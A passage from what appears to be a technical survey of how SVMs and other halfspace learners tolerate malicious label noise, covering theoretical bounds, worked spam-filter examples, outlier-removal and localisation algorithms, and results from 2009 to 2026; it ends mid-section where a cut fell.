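A learner can do more if the data include who supplied each label. In *Good Learners for Evil Teachers*, Dekel and Shamir (2009) designed an SVM for data from many annotators, or "teachers", some of whom may be malicious. It needs only one label per example and no prior information about the teachers.

In this model, each teacher receives a random share of the examples. Malicious teachers can label their examples however they like and work together, but they can't see the honest teachers' examples. Since they also can't choose which examples they receive, their mislabelling resembles Massart noise with the noise rate capped at their share of the data.

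In an ordinary SVM, w is a weighted sum of the vectors yx. An example's weight is zero if y w·x is above 1 and reaches a fixed maximum if y w·x is below 1. A good classifier disagrees with many of a malicious teacher's labels, so that teacher's examples have unusually high weights. Dekel and Shamir therefore limit each teacher's average weight. As a fraction of the maximum, it may exceed the overall average by at most s/√k, where k is the number of examples the teacher labelled and s is a parameter. In effect, this lowers the margin required on suspect teachers' labels and raises it on everyone else's.

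The guarantee compares the learned SVM with an ideal SVM trained only on the honest examples. Let b be the ratio of malicious teachers' examples to honest examples, and let W* be the length of the ideal SVM's w. If all points lie in the unit ball, an ordinary SVM trained on all the data has an objective on the honest examples that exceeds the ideal SVM's by at most b(1 + W*). For Dekel and Shamir's method, the bound is b(1 + W*) multiplied by the sum of two terms. The first is the fraction of honest examples for which the ideal w gives y w·x of at most 1 + b(1 + W*). The second is proportional to s and shrinks as teachers label more examples.

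The theorem requires that the limit doesn't penalise honest teachers too much. Dekel and Shamir prove that it probably won't affect them if s is large enough, but when teachers have equal workloads, an s that large keeps the second term above b. With 5% malicious examples and W* = 10, the bound for the ordinary SVM is 0.58. If the share in the first term is 10%, the new bound is about 0.09 for large data sets. With 25% malicious examples, the new bound is above 1.2 even in the best case, so it guarantees nothing about the error.

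The protection is also weaker when each teacher labels few examples. In Dekel and Shamir's example, 40 teachers label 25 examples each, a quarter of the teachers are malicious, and s is 3. The chance that the limit affects no honest teacher is above 93%. But the allowance is 3/√25 = 0.6, so even a teacher whose examples all have the maximum weight exceeds the limit only if the overall average is below 0.4.

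Dekel and Shamir tested the method on 800,000 Reuters news articles, with 100 teachers of whom 5 to 40 flipped every label. They measured how much the false labels raised the test error. The new method consistently did no worse than an ordinary SVM, and on three of the six classification tasks, its error rose only a fifth as much as the SVM's when 40 teachers were malicious. Dekel and Shamir acknowledge that flipping every label is a crude attack. A teacher who lies only about invoice scams would be harder to spot.

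A second algorithm, which has no proven guarantee, limits each teacher's influence during training by shrinking the updates from teachers who have already had more than their share. Ten malicious teachers increased its error by 60% to 70% as much as they increased the ordinary SVM's. Dekel and Shamir also tested this version with teachers who each labelled a single topic, so a malicious teacher could falsify nearly all the training data on that topic. The method still beat the ordinary SVM most of the time on five of the six tasks, but its advantage disappeared once more than 35% of the labels were false.

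## Why does minimising a convex loss fail at such low rates of malicious noise?

An SVM can correct for careless annotators if it knows how often they mislabel each class. Forged emails follow no such rates, so an SVM's only protection against them is the limit on the length of w, which caps the loss that a single forgery can add. This lets an SVM tolerate malicious noise at a rate of order εγ, as SmoothBoost and the Perceptron do. Long and Servedio proved in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (2011) that no other convex loss can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor if the method scores emails with a linear function of their coordinates.

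### What the hinge loss guarantees

At length 1/γ, the true separator has no hinge loss on clean examples and a loss of at most 1 + 1/γ on a forgery. If a fraction η of the examples are forgeries, its average loss is at most η(1 + 1/γ). The SVM picks the w with the lowest average loss, so its own average loss is no higher. Each clean example that the SVM misclassifies adds a loss of at least 1, so these mistakes make up at most a fraction η(1 + 1/γ) of the sample. Dividing by the share of clean examples gives

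clean error ≤ η(1 + 1/γ)/(1 − η),

plus a sampling term of order 1/(γ√n) for fresh emails.

With γ = 0.1 and 5 forgeries among 1,000 emails, the true separator has a total loss of at most 55. The SVM therefore misclassifies at most 55 of the 995 clean emails, or 5.5%. To keep the bound below ε = 0.1, the noise rate must stay below 0.9%. This is about 29 times the rate Servedio proved for SmoothBoost, because the constants are tighter, but only a tenth of the general limit of 9.1%.

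The bound becomes worthless when η is close to γ, and an SVM can then fail completely. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which a single number x describes each email. There are 475 spam emails at 0.05 and 475 genuine ones at −0.05. The adversary adds 50 forgeries, 25 at 1 labelled "genuine" and 25 at −1 labelled "spam". The true rule, with w = 20, has no loss on the clean emails but a loss of 21 on each forgery, or 1,050 in total. The opposite rule, with w = −1, has a loss of 1.05 on each clean email and none on the forgeries, or 997.5 in total. Because the SVM minimises total loss, it chooses the opposite rule and gets all 950 clean emails wrong.

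The same thing happens with any standard convex loss. Near zero, every such loss is almost a straight line, so an email affects w in proportion to its distance from the boundary. Fifty forgeries at distance 1 therefore have a larger total effect than 950 clean emails at distance 0.05. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that however few bad examples there are, a small enough margin can drive the error arbitrarily close to 100%.

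### How the hinge loss compares with other convex losses

Suppose some halfspace is wrong, or right by less than the margin γ, on only a fraction ν of the examples. Ben-David and colleagues asked what error a learner can then guarantee by minimising a convex loss. They measured error on the training data, including any false labels.

For the hinge loss, the argument above gives an error of at most (1 + 1/γ)ν. They proved that for every convex loss there are data on which the error is at least half this bound, capped at one half. With γ = 0.1 and ν = 1%, minimising the hinge loss guarantees an error of at most 11%, and no convex loss can guarantee less than 5.5%. Switching to another convex loss can therefore improve the guarantee by at most a factor of two.

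A convex loss that grows faster than the hinge loss can make the worst case much worse. When the margin γ is 0.1, the true separator can score −10 on a falsely labelled example far from the boundary. The hinge loss at that score is 11, while the squared hinge loss is 121 and AdaBoost's exponential loss is about 22,000. At this margin, one bad example in 13,000 is enough to force an error of 12.5% under the exponential loss, whereas the hinge loss keeps the error below 0.1%. The squared hinge loss becomes much worse than the hinge loss only at thin margins. With γ = 0.001 and one bad example in 100,000, its error can reach 7.8%, compared with at most 1% for the hinge loss. The logistic loss grows linearly for large mistakes, so its lower bound depends on the margin in much the same way as the hinge loss's.

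The data behind the general lower bound contain false labels but no forged emails. In a version with 1,000 emails, 936 genuine emails lie at −0.1, 54 spam emails at 0.1 and 10 blatant scams at 1. The adversary flips the labels of the ten scams. If the SVM keeps the true boundary at zero, each false label adds 11 to the loss, for a total of 110. If it gives every email a score of −1, the loss is 2 on each of the 54 other spam emails and zero on the scams, for a total of 108. The SVM therefore classifies every email as genuine. Flipping 1% of the labels has produced a clean error of 6.4%, because the filter misses all 64 spam emails.

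If ten labels were flipped at random here, the SVM would still find the true boundary, because about nine of the flips would fall on genuine emails near that boundary, where each adds a loss of only 2.

Researchers have also attacked SVMs in experiments. Motivated by tasks such as spam filtering and intrusion detection, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert the SVM's training. They also proposed a defence that corrects the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between pairs of examples that a kernel SVM uses in training. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) let the adversary flip up to a fixed number of labels and treated the choice of which to flip as an optimisation problem. The resulting attack significantly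 reduced the SVM's performance.

### Long and Servedio's two-point example

A malicious adversary can place forged emails wherever they most affect the learned classifier, so it doesn't need real emails far from the boundary. Long and Servedio showed this with clean data consisting of only two points in the plane, both positive ("spam" here).

A rare kind of spam makes up a fraction 2ε of clean mail and lies at (γ′, 0), where γ′ = γ/√(1 − γ²) is slightly larger than γ. The rest of the mail lies at (0, 1). The true separator is the unit vector (√(1 − γ²), γ), which gives both points a score of γ, so the data have the required margin.

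The adversary uses half of its turns to insert an email at (1, 0) labelled "genuine". This forgery lies in the same direction as the rare spam but, for γ = 0.1, is about ten times as far from the origin. The adversary uses the other half to insert an email at (0, 1), also labelled "genuine".

Let v = (v₁, v₂) be the learner's weight vector and φ(y v·x) its loss on an example. The rare spam has a score of γ′v₁, so the learner can recognise it only if v₁ is positive. Ignoring sampling fluctuations, the part of the average loss that depends on v₁ is

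2ε(1 − η) φ(γ′v₁) + (η/2) φ(−v₁).

Its slope at v₁ = 0 is

φ′(0) × [2ε(1 − η)γ′ − η/2].

φ′(0) is negative, because a useful loss has to fall as the score improves. As long as the bracket is positive, the slope is negative, and the learner can lower its loss by raising v₁ above zero. Once the bracket becomes negative, the slope is positive, and the learner lowers its loss by moving v₁ below zero. The sign changes at

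η = 4εγ′/(1 + 4εγ′).

For ε = γ = 0.1, this is 3.9%.

Because the loss is convex, no larger v₁ can give a better minimum. As v₁ rises from zero, the rare spam moves to higher scores, where the loss is flatter, while the forgery moves to lower scores, where the loss is at least as steep. So if the forgery's loss changes faster than the rare spam's at v₁ = 0, it also does so at every positive v₁. Above 3.9% noise, the minimum has a negative v₁ whatever the value of v₂, and the classifier misses all the rare spam. Its clean error is then at least 2ε, or 20%, which is twice what the user allowed.

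The table shows what an SVM does with 1,000 such emails at 5% noise. The true rule, scaled to length 1/γ = 10, is (9.95, 1).

| Emails | Number | Hinge loss on each, true rule (9.95, 1) | Hinge loss on each, SVM's choice (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare spam at (0.1005, 0) | 190 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Common spam at (0, 1) | 760 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgeries at (1, 0), labelled "genuine" | 25 | 10.95 | 0 |
| Forgeries at (0, 1), labelled "genuine" | 25 | 2 | 2 |
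| Total hinge loss | | 324 | 259 |
| Labels contradicted | | 50 | 215 |

The SVM selects a rule that contradicts more than four times as many labels as the true rule does. A learner that counted mistakes would select the true rule until the forgeries at (1, 0) outnumbered the rare spam, which happens at a noise rate of 4ε/(1 + 4ε), or 29%. The convex loss fails at a much lower rate because it weights each forgery by its distance, which is why the limit includes the factor γ.

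More data does not help, because the sign of the slope depends only on the proportions of the four kinds of email. Long and Servedio state their theorem for the higher noise rate of 16εγ, which is 16% in this example. The extra noise allows for chance variation in the sample, so they can prove that the learner's probability of success is exponentially small in 1/γ. For samples of at most 1/(32εγ²) examples, they use a different construction with about 1/γ² dimensions, in which no learner has enough data to succeed, even without noise.

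A small change to the example shows that the guarantee for the hinge loss is almost exact. The forgeries at (0, 1) stop losses such as the exponential from falling forever as v₂ grows. The hinge loss reaches its minimum without them, so the adversary can put every forgery at (1, 0). If the rare spam makes up slightly more than a fraction ε of the mail, the SVM's error then exceeds ε at noise rates above about εγ′/(1 + εγ′), which is 1.0% when ε = γ = 0.1. The guarantee holds below 0.9%, so the SVM's breaking point lies between these two values.

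The theorem concerns how much noise a learner can tolerate at a given margin. It does not follow from the pair's 2008 result on convex boosters, because that proof fixes the noise rate first and then chooses a thin enough margin.

### Which losses and penalties the theorem covers

Long and Servedio's theorem applies to every loss φ that is convex, differentiable, non-negative and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The exponential, logistic and squared hinge losses all qualify. The hinge loss does not, because it is not differentiable at a score of 1, but the calculation still covers it because it uses only the slope at zero, where the hinge loss is differentiable. The squared loss (1 − t)² does not qualify either, because it increases for scores t above 1, but its slope at zero is −2 and the sign changes at the same noise rate.

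The learner may also add a penalty on large weights. The theorem allows any penalty that is a sum of terms τ(v₁) + τ(v₂) + …, where τ is convex, differentiable and never negative, and τ(0) = 0. The squared length of v is one such penalty. τ has its minimum at zero, so its slope there is zero and it adds nothing to the slope of the loss at v₁ = 0. A penalty of any strength can therefore pull v₁ towards zero but not past it.

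A fixed limit on the length of w doesn't help either. Above the critical noise rate, reducing a positive v₁ to zero lowers the loss and shortens the vector, so the SVM's solution never has a positive v₁. The theorem doesn't cover the lasso penalty |v₁| + |v₂|, which has a corner at zero. This penalty can hold v₁ at exactly zero, but the rare spam then gets a score of zero, which doesn't indicate that it is spam.

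### Voting among random halfspaces

Long and Servedio also found an efficient algorithm that tolerates noise rates above the εγ limit. It uses a smooth booster, which caps the weight of every example, and a weak learner that creates its rules without looking at the data.

The weak learner draws a unit vector v at random and considers the halfspace with v as its weight vector. With probability one half, v makes an acute angle with the true vector u. Suppose it does, and take a positive example x. Because of the margin, the angle between x and u is at most π/2 − γ. In the plane that contains x and u, the direction of v is equally likely to be anywhere within a right angle of u on either side. The halfspace misclassifies x only if v is more than a right angle away from x, which has a probability of at most

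(π/2 − γ)/π = ½ − γ/π.

With γ = 0.1, a random halfspace on the correct side therefore classifies each clean example correctly with probability at least 53.2%. Maria-Florina Balcan and Avrim Blum had already boosted random halfspaces of this kind on noise-free data.

Long and Servedio's improvement is to take the majority vote of k random halfspaces. The vote is more reliable than a single halfspace because the halfspaces are independent and each has a small bias towards the correct answer. This bias raises the expected number of correct votes by an amount proportional to k, while chance variation grows only like √k. As long as the bias is small, the vote's advantage over guessing is therefore about √k times that of one halfspace. For k = 3 and γ = 0.1, the vote is correct with probability 54.8%.

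The vote works this way only if all k vectors lie on the correct side of u, which happens with probability 1/2ᵏ. The weak learner draws new sets of halfspaces until it finds a good one, so k can't be large. If k is about log(1/γ), each set succeeds with probability at least about γ², and a number of attempts polynomial in 1/γ is enough, whereas k = 1/γ would require exponentially many. The running time therefore limits the gain in advantage to a factor of order √log(1/γ).

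The weak learner tests each candidate vote on examples drawn with the booster's current weights and returns the one with the fewest errors. Forgeries can't affect how it creates the candidates, as they can when the weak learner averages the data. They can only distort the test, and if they hold a fraction q of the weight, they change a candidate's measured error by at most q. A good candidate still beats guessing if q is smaller than its advantage, which is of order γ√log(1/γ). The booster keeps q to a small multiple of η/ε, so the algorithm tolerates a noise rate of order

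εγ√log(1/γ).

The extra factor, √log(1/γ), is small. With natural logarithms, it is 1.5 for γ = 0.1, 2.1 for γ = 0.01 and 3.7 for γ = 0.000001. At ordinary margins, constants can cancel it. On clean data with γ = 0.1, Servedio's averaging rule has an advantage of 5 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a vote among three random halfspaces. With γ = 0.01, a vote among five random halfspaces has an average advantage of 0.60 points, compared with 0.50 for averaging.

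The constants in the proof are far worse, because Long and Servedio made little effort to optimise them. At ε = γ = 0.1, the proof covers only about 1.5 forgeries per million examples, while the simple argument for the hinge loss covers 9,000. The algorithm also needs more data as the number of coordinates grows, and its final classifier is a vote among many votes instead of a single halfspace. The result matters mainly because it shows that εγ limits one family of methods, not efficient learning in general.

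### Kernels, and progress since 2011

Linear scores fail on the two-point example, but a kernel SVM, which also minimises a convex loss, could easily use a curved boundary to separate the rare spam at (0.1005, 0) from the forgeries at (1, 0). A year after Long and Servedio's paper, *Learning Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (Birnbaum and Shwartz, 2012) showed that an efficient learner can in some cases improve on the hinge loss's factor of 1/γ, and extended its results to malicious noise.

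In *The complexity of learning halfspaces using generalized linear methods*, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2012) describe that learner as a kernel method. They compare algorithms by approximation ratio, which is the factor by which an algorithm's error can exceed ν, the error of the best halfspace with margin γ. A ratio of r corresponds to tolerating a noise rate of about ε/r. The plain SVM has a ratio of order 1/γ. Birnbaum and Shwartz's kernel method and Long and Servedio's booster both reduce it to order (1/γ)/√log(1/γ).

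Daniely and colleagues proved that kernels can't do much better. For every efficient kernel method and every convex loss that is at least 1 on each mistake, there are data on which the ratio is at least 1/γ divided by some power of log(1/γ). This holds for any kernel, even one that is hard to compute. To reduce the ratio to (1/γ)^0.9, for example, a kernel method needs a running time exponential in 1/γ. Curved boundaries can therefore handle the two-point example, but they fail on other data at nearly the same noise rate.

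This result doesn't apply to boosting over random halfspaces, so a different kind of algorithm might still do much better. Daniely and colleagues cite a proof that, under a complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm achieves a constant ratio. That leaves a wide gap between a constant and 1/γ.

*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) still lists Long and Servedio's εγ√log(1/γ) as the best rate for efficient algorithms that assume a margin and nothing else about the data. Shen also points out that when the margin is as small as 1/d in d dimensions, rates of order εγ are no better than the ε/d that Kearns and Li achieved without assuming a margin.

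The large gains since then rely on extra assumptions about how the clean data are spread out. Talwar showed that under such assumptions even an ordinary SVM can tolerate far more noise. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) also attributes tolerance of constant noise rates to combining such assumptions with a margin. For data with only a margin, Long and Servedio asked in 2011 whether an efficient algorithm can beat their rate and whether one can match it with a single halfspace.

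## How much does it help to know the shape of the data?

Given only that the clean data have a margin γ, an efficient learner can tolerate malicious noise at a rate of order εγ, and little more. It can tolerate more if it is also given the distribution of the clean data. A forged example that shifts the classifier a lot must lie unusually far out in some direction, and many forgeries that shift it the same way make the data look unusual in that direction. The learner can search for such directions without being told which examples are forged.

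The simplest assumption is that clean points are uniform on a sphere of radius 1. A broader one is that their distribution is log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density is concave. Gaussian, exponential and logistic distributions qualify, as does the uniform distribution on any convex body. Most theorems also require the distribution to be isotropic, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and the true hyperplane to pass through the origin.

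The proofs rely on two properties of isotropic log-concave data. First, points far from the centre are rare. In any given direction, at most a fraction e^(1−t) of the data lies more than t from the centre, or about 0.01% for t = 10. Second, the data can't concentrate near a hyperplane, because a slab of width s contains at most a fraction s of it.

### Removing forgeries that pull together

Servedio's averaging learner uses the average of yx as its weight vector. On a sphere in d dimensions, most points lie close to any given hyperplane through the centre, so the clean average is only about 0.8/√d long, or 0.008 when d = 10,000. If 1% of the examples are forgeries at a single point directly opposite the true direction, they contribute 0.01 and reverse the classifier.

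Adam Kalai and three co-authors showed in 2005 that this averaging learner tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order ε/√d. They raised the rate to about ε/d^(1/4) by removing pairs of examples that lie very close together, since random points on a high-dimensional sphere rarely do.

Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, detect coordinated forgeries with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Given n examples, their algorithm does the following:

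1. It finds the unit vector w with the largest average of (w·x)² over the sample.
2. If this average is below 10 ln(n)/d, it stops removing examples and returns the average of yx.
3. Otherwise, it removes every example for which (w·x)² is at least 10 ln(n)/d and goes back to step 1.

On clean data, the average of (w·x)² is about 1/d in every direction w, so any large excess must come from forgeries. With d = 10,000 and n = 10¹², each pass removes at least 11 billion forgeries and at most 1.7 million clean examples.

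The surviving forgeries can do only limited harm. For simplicity, suppose the learner lets forgeries add at most 1/d to the average of (w·x)². If they make up a fraction η of the data and all lie at distance t along w, they add ηt², so t is at most 1/√(ηd). Their contribution to the average of yx is then at most √(η/d). The clean examples contribute about 0.8/√d, so the ratio no longer depends on the dimension. With d = 10,000 and η = 1%, the forgeries can lie at most 0.1 along w and contribute 0.001, compared with 0.008 from the clean examples. They can turn the classifier by about 7 degrees, which gives a clean error of 4%.

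The actual algorithm's threshold is higher by a logarithmic factor, and the tolerable rate is of order ε²/log(d/ε). This rate depends far less on the dimension than ε/d^(1/4) does, but the extra factor of ε makes it much smaller. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.1 the new rate is higher only above about 100 million dimensions. With d = 10,000 and n = 10¹², the threshold is 0.028, so the algorithm would not remove any of the 1% of forgeries that reversed the classifier.

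### Boosting on log-concave data

For log-concave data, the average of yx may point well away from the true direction even without noise. Klivans and colleagues therefore use averaging with outlier removal as a weak learner inside a smooth booster. The booster's reweighting increases the probability of any event by a factor of at most 1/ε, so a noise rate of η becomes at most η/ε for the weak learner, and clean points far from the centre remain rare.

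The weak learner adapts its removal rule to the new distribution. Whenever the average of (w·x)² in some direction w exceeds c² ln²(d/ε), where c is a constant, it removes every example with |w·x| above c ln(d/ε).

To beat guessing, the weak learner needs enough clean examples away from the true boundary. At most a fraction ε/2 of the original data lies within ε/4 of the boundary, and reweighting can raise that share to at most half. The average distance from the boundary is therefore at least ε/8. The remaining forged examples contribute at most about √(η/ε) × ln(d/ε), where η is the noise rate. To keep this below a small multiple of ε, η must be at most of order ε³/log²(d/ε), which is 0.0012% at ε = 0.1 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants.

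If the adversary can change only labels, the points keep their log-concave distribution, so the learner can skip outlier removal. The learner can then tolerate a false-label rate of order ε³/log(1/ε), which is about 0.04% at ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. On uniform data, plain averaging tolerates a much higher rate of false labels, of order ε/√log(1/ε).

### Learning in a shrinking band

The algorithm in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) tolerates both malicious noise and adversarial label noise at a rate of order ε when the data is isotropic and log-concave. Like an SVM, it minimises a hinge loss. Minimising that loss over the whole data set would tolerate malicious noise only at a rate of order ε²/√d, so the algorithm minimises it in a narrow band around the current hyperplane and repeats the process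 in ever narrower bands.

Suppose the data are Gaussian and the current weight vector w has an error of 10%, which means that it is 18 degrees from the target. One round could go as follows:

1. The learner keeps only the emails within 0.52 of the current hyperplane. This band holds 40% of clean mail.
2. It gives each of these emails a weight between 0 and 1, with low weights for suspected forgeries.
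3. Among the vectors v close to w, it finds one that nearly minimises the weighted average of max(0, 1 − y v·x/τ), where τ is a small fraction of the width of the band.
4. It rescales that vector to length 1 and starts the next round with a narrower band.

The band makes the task easier because the hyperplanes still under consideration hardly differ outside it. Outside the band, w and the target disagree on only about 0.5% of all mail. A candidate within 18 degrees of w also disagrees with w there on at most 0.5% of all mail, so its errors outside the band make up at most 1% of all mail. The learner can therefore halve the total error to 5% by reducing the error inside the band from w's 24% to 10%.

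Later rounds are no harder. Once the overall error is down to 1%, a band a tenth as wide holds about 4% of the mail, and an error of 10% inside that band is again enough to halve the overall error. Because each round halves the error, the number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε grows only like log(1/ε).

The adversary can put all its forgeries in the band. If forgeries are 0.1% of the data, they can make up about 2.4% of the mail in a band that holds 4% of the clean mail. The narrowest band holds a fraction of the clean mail proportional to ε, so the share of forgeries in it stays small as long as η is a small enough multiple of ε.

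The learner also has to shrink τ as the band narrows. If τ stayed at 1, clean scores in a narrow band would be close to zero, where the hinge loss is nearly a straight line. Distant forgeries could then dominate the total loss. With a small τ, the true hyperplane has a positive loss only on clean emails within τ of it, which make up a small share of the band.

A flipped label changes the loss of a candidate v by at most 2|v·x|/τ. All candidates point in nearly the same direction as w, so |v·x| in the band is typically at most a constant multiple of τ. If an adversary can change only labels, this limits the damage enough that the learner can skip step 2.

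A malicious adversary can place a forgery inside the band but very far along it. If that distance is 1,000, tilting the hyperplane by one degree towards the forgery changes its score by about 17. The weights in step 2 prevent such a forgery from dominating. They must add up to nearly the number of emails in the band, and for every candidate v, the weighted average of (v·x)² must stay below a constant multiple of b² + r². Here b is the distance from the current hyperplane to the edge of the band, and r is the largest distance allowed between v and w. Weights of 1 for clean emails and 0 for forgeries meet both conditions, so a solution exists. The learner may find different weights, but any solution limits the harm forgeries can do.

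This test is much stricter than the one Klivans and colleagues use, because it covers only directions close to w. In the round that starts at 1% error, b is about 0.05, so the average (v·x)² for clean emails is well under 0.01 in these directions, compared with 1 in a typical direction.

Awasthi and colleagues point out that a variant of Kearns and Li's construction works even for uniform data. Therefore, even a learner that knows the distribution cannot tolerate malicious noise above ε/(1 + ε), and the noise rate that localisation tolerates is optimal up to a constant factor. Tolerating a rate that does not shrink with ε requires further assumptions, and Shen achieved it by also assuming a margin.

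When the noise is weaker, knowing the shape of the data can help efficient learners overcome barriers they face on arbitrary data. Awasthi and colleagues report that Daniely combined localisation with polynomial methods to get the error on noisy labels within any constant factor above 1 of the best halfspace's error when the data is uniform. They also cite efficient algorithms for uniform data with Massart noise whose error gets arbitrarily close to the optimum, rather than just to the cap on the flip probabilities.

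### Nasty noise and more complex rules

Until 2017, halfspaces through the origin were the only class known to be efficiently learnable under malicious noise with error independent of the dimension. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) extended this kind of guarantee to richer classes and to an adversary who can also delete clean examples.

The method estimates the Chow parameters, which are the correlations between the label and products of up to k features. With k = 1, these are the coordinates of the average of yx. With k = 2 and 100 features, there are 5,151, including squares and the constant term. The Chow parameters are enough to identify any rule that depends on the sign of a polynomial of degree k. With k = 2, for example, the rule could accept emails whose score falls within a certain range.

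Forgeries can distort these correlations only if some polynomial p takes unusually large values on them. The expected average of p(x)² on clean data is known, and an eigenvalue computation finds the polynomial whose average is most inflated. The learner removes the examples with extreme values of that polynomial and repeats this until no average is too high. Deleted examples do less harm, because extreme values are so rare in clean data that a small fraction of it can't contribute much to any correlation.

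For Gaussian data, the resulting error is of order η for every halfspace, including those whose boundary does not pass through the origin. No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The algorithm first uses the correlations to find a halfspace with an error of order η√log(1/η), then refines it by localisation. For log-concave data with known mean and covariance, the error is of order √η.

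More complex rules are harder to recover. For polynomials of degree k, the error is about η^(1/(k+1)) at noise rate η, so for k = 2 a noise rate of 0.1% gives an error of about 10%, ignoring constants. Diakonikolas and colleagues also learn intersections of a fixed number of halfspaces, which accept an email only if it passes several linear tests. On Gaussian data, the learner can use the labels' correlations with products of two features to find the few directions that matter, then search that small space exhaustively. On arbitrary data, nobody knows how to learn an intersection of even two halfspaces efficiently, even without noise.

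### Fewer examples and faster algorithms

In the original analysis of localisation, the number of examples required grew roughly as d³, where d is the dimension. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, proved that about d/ε examples are enough for the same algorithm, a number that is close to the minimum even without noise. The learner needs labels only for emails in the band, so the number of labels grows with d and only logarithmically with 1/ε. Shen also extended the guarantee to nasty noise, but only if the learner may request a new sample in each round, whereas in the usual model the adversary sees all the data at once.

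Running time was a bigger obstacle, because finding the weights took about nd⁴ steps. In *PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise in Nearly Linear Time*, Shen (2023) reduced this to about nd by repeatedly lowering the weights of examples that stand out in suspicious directions. Ignoring constants, the number of steps falls from about 2 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10⁸ when ε = 0.1 and d = 1,000.

Shen also describes a simpler method for Gaussian data. The vector √(π/2) yx has the true unit weight vector as its mean, so the learner can use any fast algorithm that estimates a mean from corrupted data. This method tolerates slightly less noise and needs more examples.

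The table omits constants, and the columns for examples and running time also omit most logarithmic factors.

| Method | Clean data | Malicious noise rate | Rate at ε = 0.1, d = 1,000 | Examples n | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Uniform | ε/√d | 0.32% | d²/ε² | nd |
| Averaging without close pairs | Uniform | ε/(d log(d/ε))^(1/4) | 1.0% | d²/ε² | n²d |
| Klivans and colleagues | Uniform | ε²/log(d/ε) | 0.11% | d³/ε² | nd³ |
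| Klivans and colleagues | Log-concave | ε³/log²(d/ε) | 0.0012% | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Robust mean estimation | Gaussian | ε/log(1/ε) | 4.3% | d/ε² | nd |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Log-concave | ε | 10% | d/ε | nd⁴ |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Gaussian | ε (also under nasty noise) | 10% | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Shen, 2023 | Log-concave | ε | 10% | d/ε | nd |

The 10% entries show only how the rates scale. The true values must be below the general limit of 9.1%, and the papers prove only that a rate of some positive constant times ε is tolerable.

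### What happens if the assumption is wrong

Real emails are unlikely to follow a log-concave distribution, which has a single peak and no separate clusters. In the running example, 40 of the 1,000 emails belong to one invoice scam. Suppose the assumed distribution has an average (w·x)² of 1 in every direction, but these emails lie 10 units out in a direction defined by words that other mail rarely uses. They alone add 4 to the average in that direction, as 40 forgeries at the same distance would. Outlier removal may therefore delete them even if all their labels are correct, and the filter would then learn nothing about the scam.

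The learner also has to know at least roughly the mean and covariance of the clean data to recognise an inflated average. If it estimates them from the corrupted sample, the forged examples distort the estimates too.

Data can also pass every variance check and still violate the assumption. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The mean is zero and the variance is 1 in every direction, as for a standard Gaussian. The weight vectors (1, 0.999) and (0.999, 1) are only 0.06 degrees apart, so on Gaussian data they would disagree on 0.03% of points. Here they disagree whenever the two features differ, so a learner could come this close to the true direction and still be wrong on half the data. The guarantee that Diakonikolas and colleagues prove for such features is therefore much weaker. Ignoring constants, at a noise rate of 0.1% it allows an error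 of about 22%, compared with 0.1% for Gaussian data.

A learner could easily spot this particular failure, because half the emails would lie in a very narrow band around either hyperplane. But no learner can check the whole shape of a distribution in many dimensions. Even splitting each of 1,000 axes in two gives about 10³⁰¹ regions, far more than any sample could cover.

The learner can still test the result if it has an upper bound on the noise rate. Suppose the target error is 10% and at most 1% of examples are malicious. If the assumption about the data's shape holds, the classifier should disagree with at most 10.9% of the labels in a fresh noisy sample, even if it disagrees with the label of every malicious example. If it does, its error on clean data is at most 11.0% under malicious noise and 12% under nasty noise, whatever the distribution, ignoring sampling fluctuations.

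If a classifier fails the test, the assumed distribution or noise rate is wrong, but the learner can't tell which. The learner also doesn't get a better classifier, and if Daniely's complexity assumption is correct, for some distributions no efficient algorithm could find one.

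## When can a support vector machine withstand a constant fraction of adversarial labels?

An SVM can tolerate malicious noise at a rate of order εγ assuming only a margin γ, and localisation can tolerate a rate of order ε assuming only a log-concave distribution. Both methods tolerate less noise as the target error ε shrinks. Talwar showed in 2020 that this trade-off can disappear when the clean data have a margin and also form a few large, compact clusters. An ordinary SVM then classifies almost every clean example correctly, even if an adversary flips a constant fraction of the labels.

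### Dense pancakes and the hereditary sum norm

The theorem has one condition on the clean examples and one on the corrupted ones. The first requires clean examples to have other clean examples at a similar signed distance along a unit vector v. For a clean example z with label y, this distance is y v·z. The pancake of z is the slab of all examples whose signed distance along v is within τ of z's. It is ρ-dense if it contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean examples.

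Clean data satisfy the dense pancakes condition with parameters τ, ρ and β if, for every direction v, at most a fraction β of the clean examples have a pancake that is not ρ-dense. These examples may differ between directions.

The second condition limits the corrupted examples. Training on an example moves the SVM's weight vector w in the direction yx, so a group of corrupted examples does the most damage when these vectors point in the same direction. The hereditary sum norm of a set O of corrupted examples is the greatest length that the sum of the vectors yx reaches over all subsets of O. It is at most |O|, the number of corrupted examples, because each vector has length at most 1.

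Suppose the clean examples have margin γ and satisfy the pancake condition with τ ≤ γ/2. Talwar proved that if

(1 − η)ργn > 2 × (hereditary sum norm of O),

then the SVM with length limit 1/γ has a clean error of at most β. The noise rate η appears in the condition but not in the error, so β can be far smaller than η.

### Why the SVM can't misclassify an email in a dense pancake

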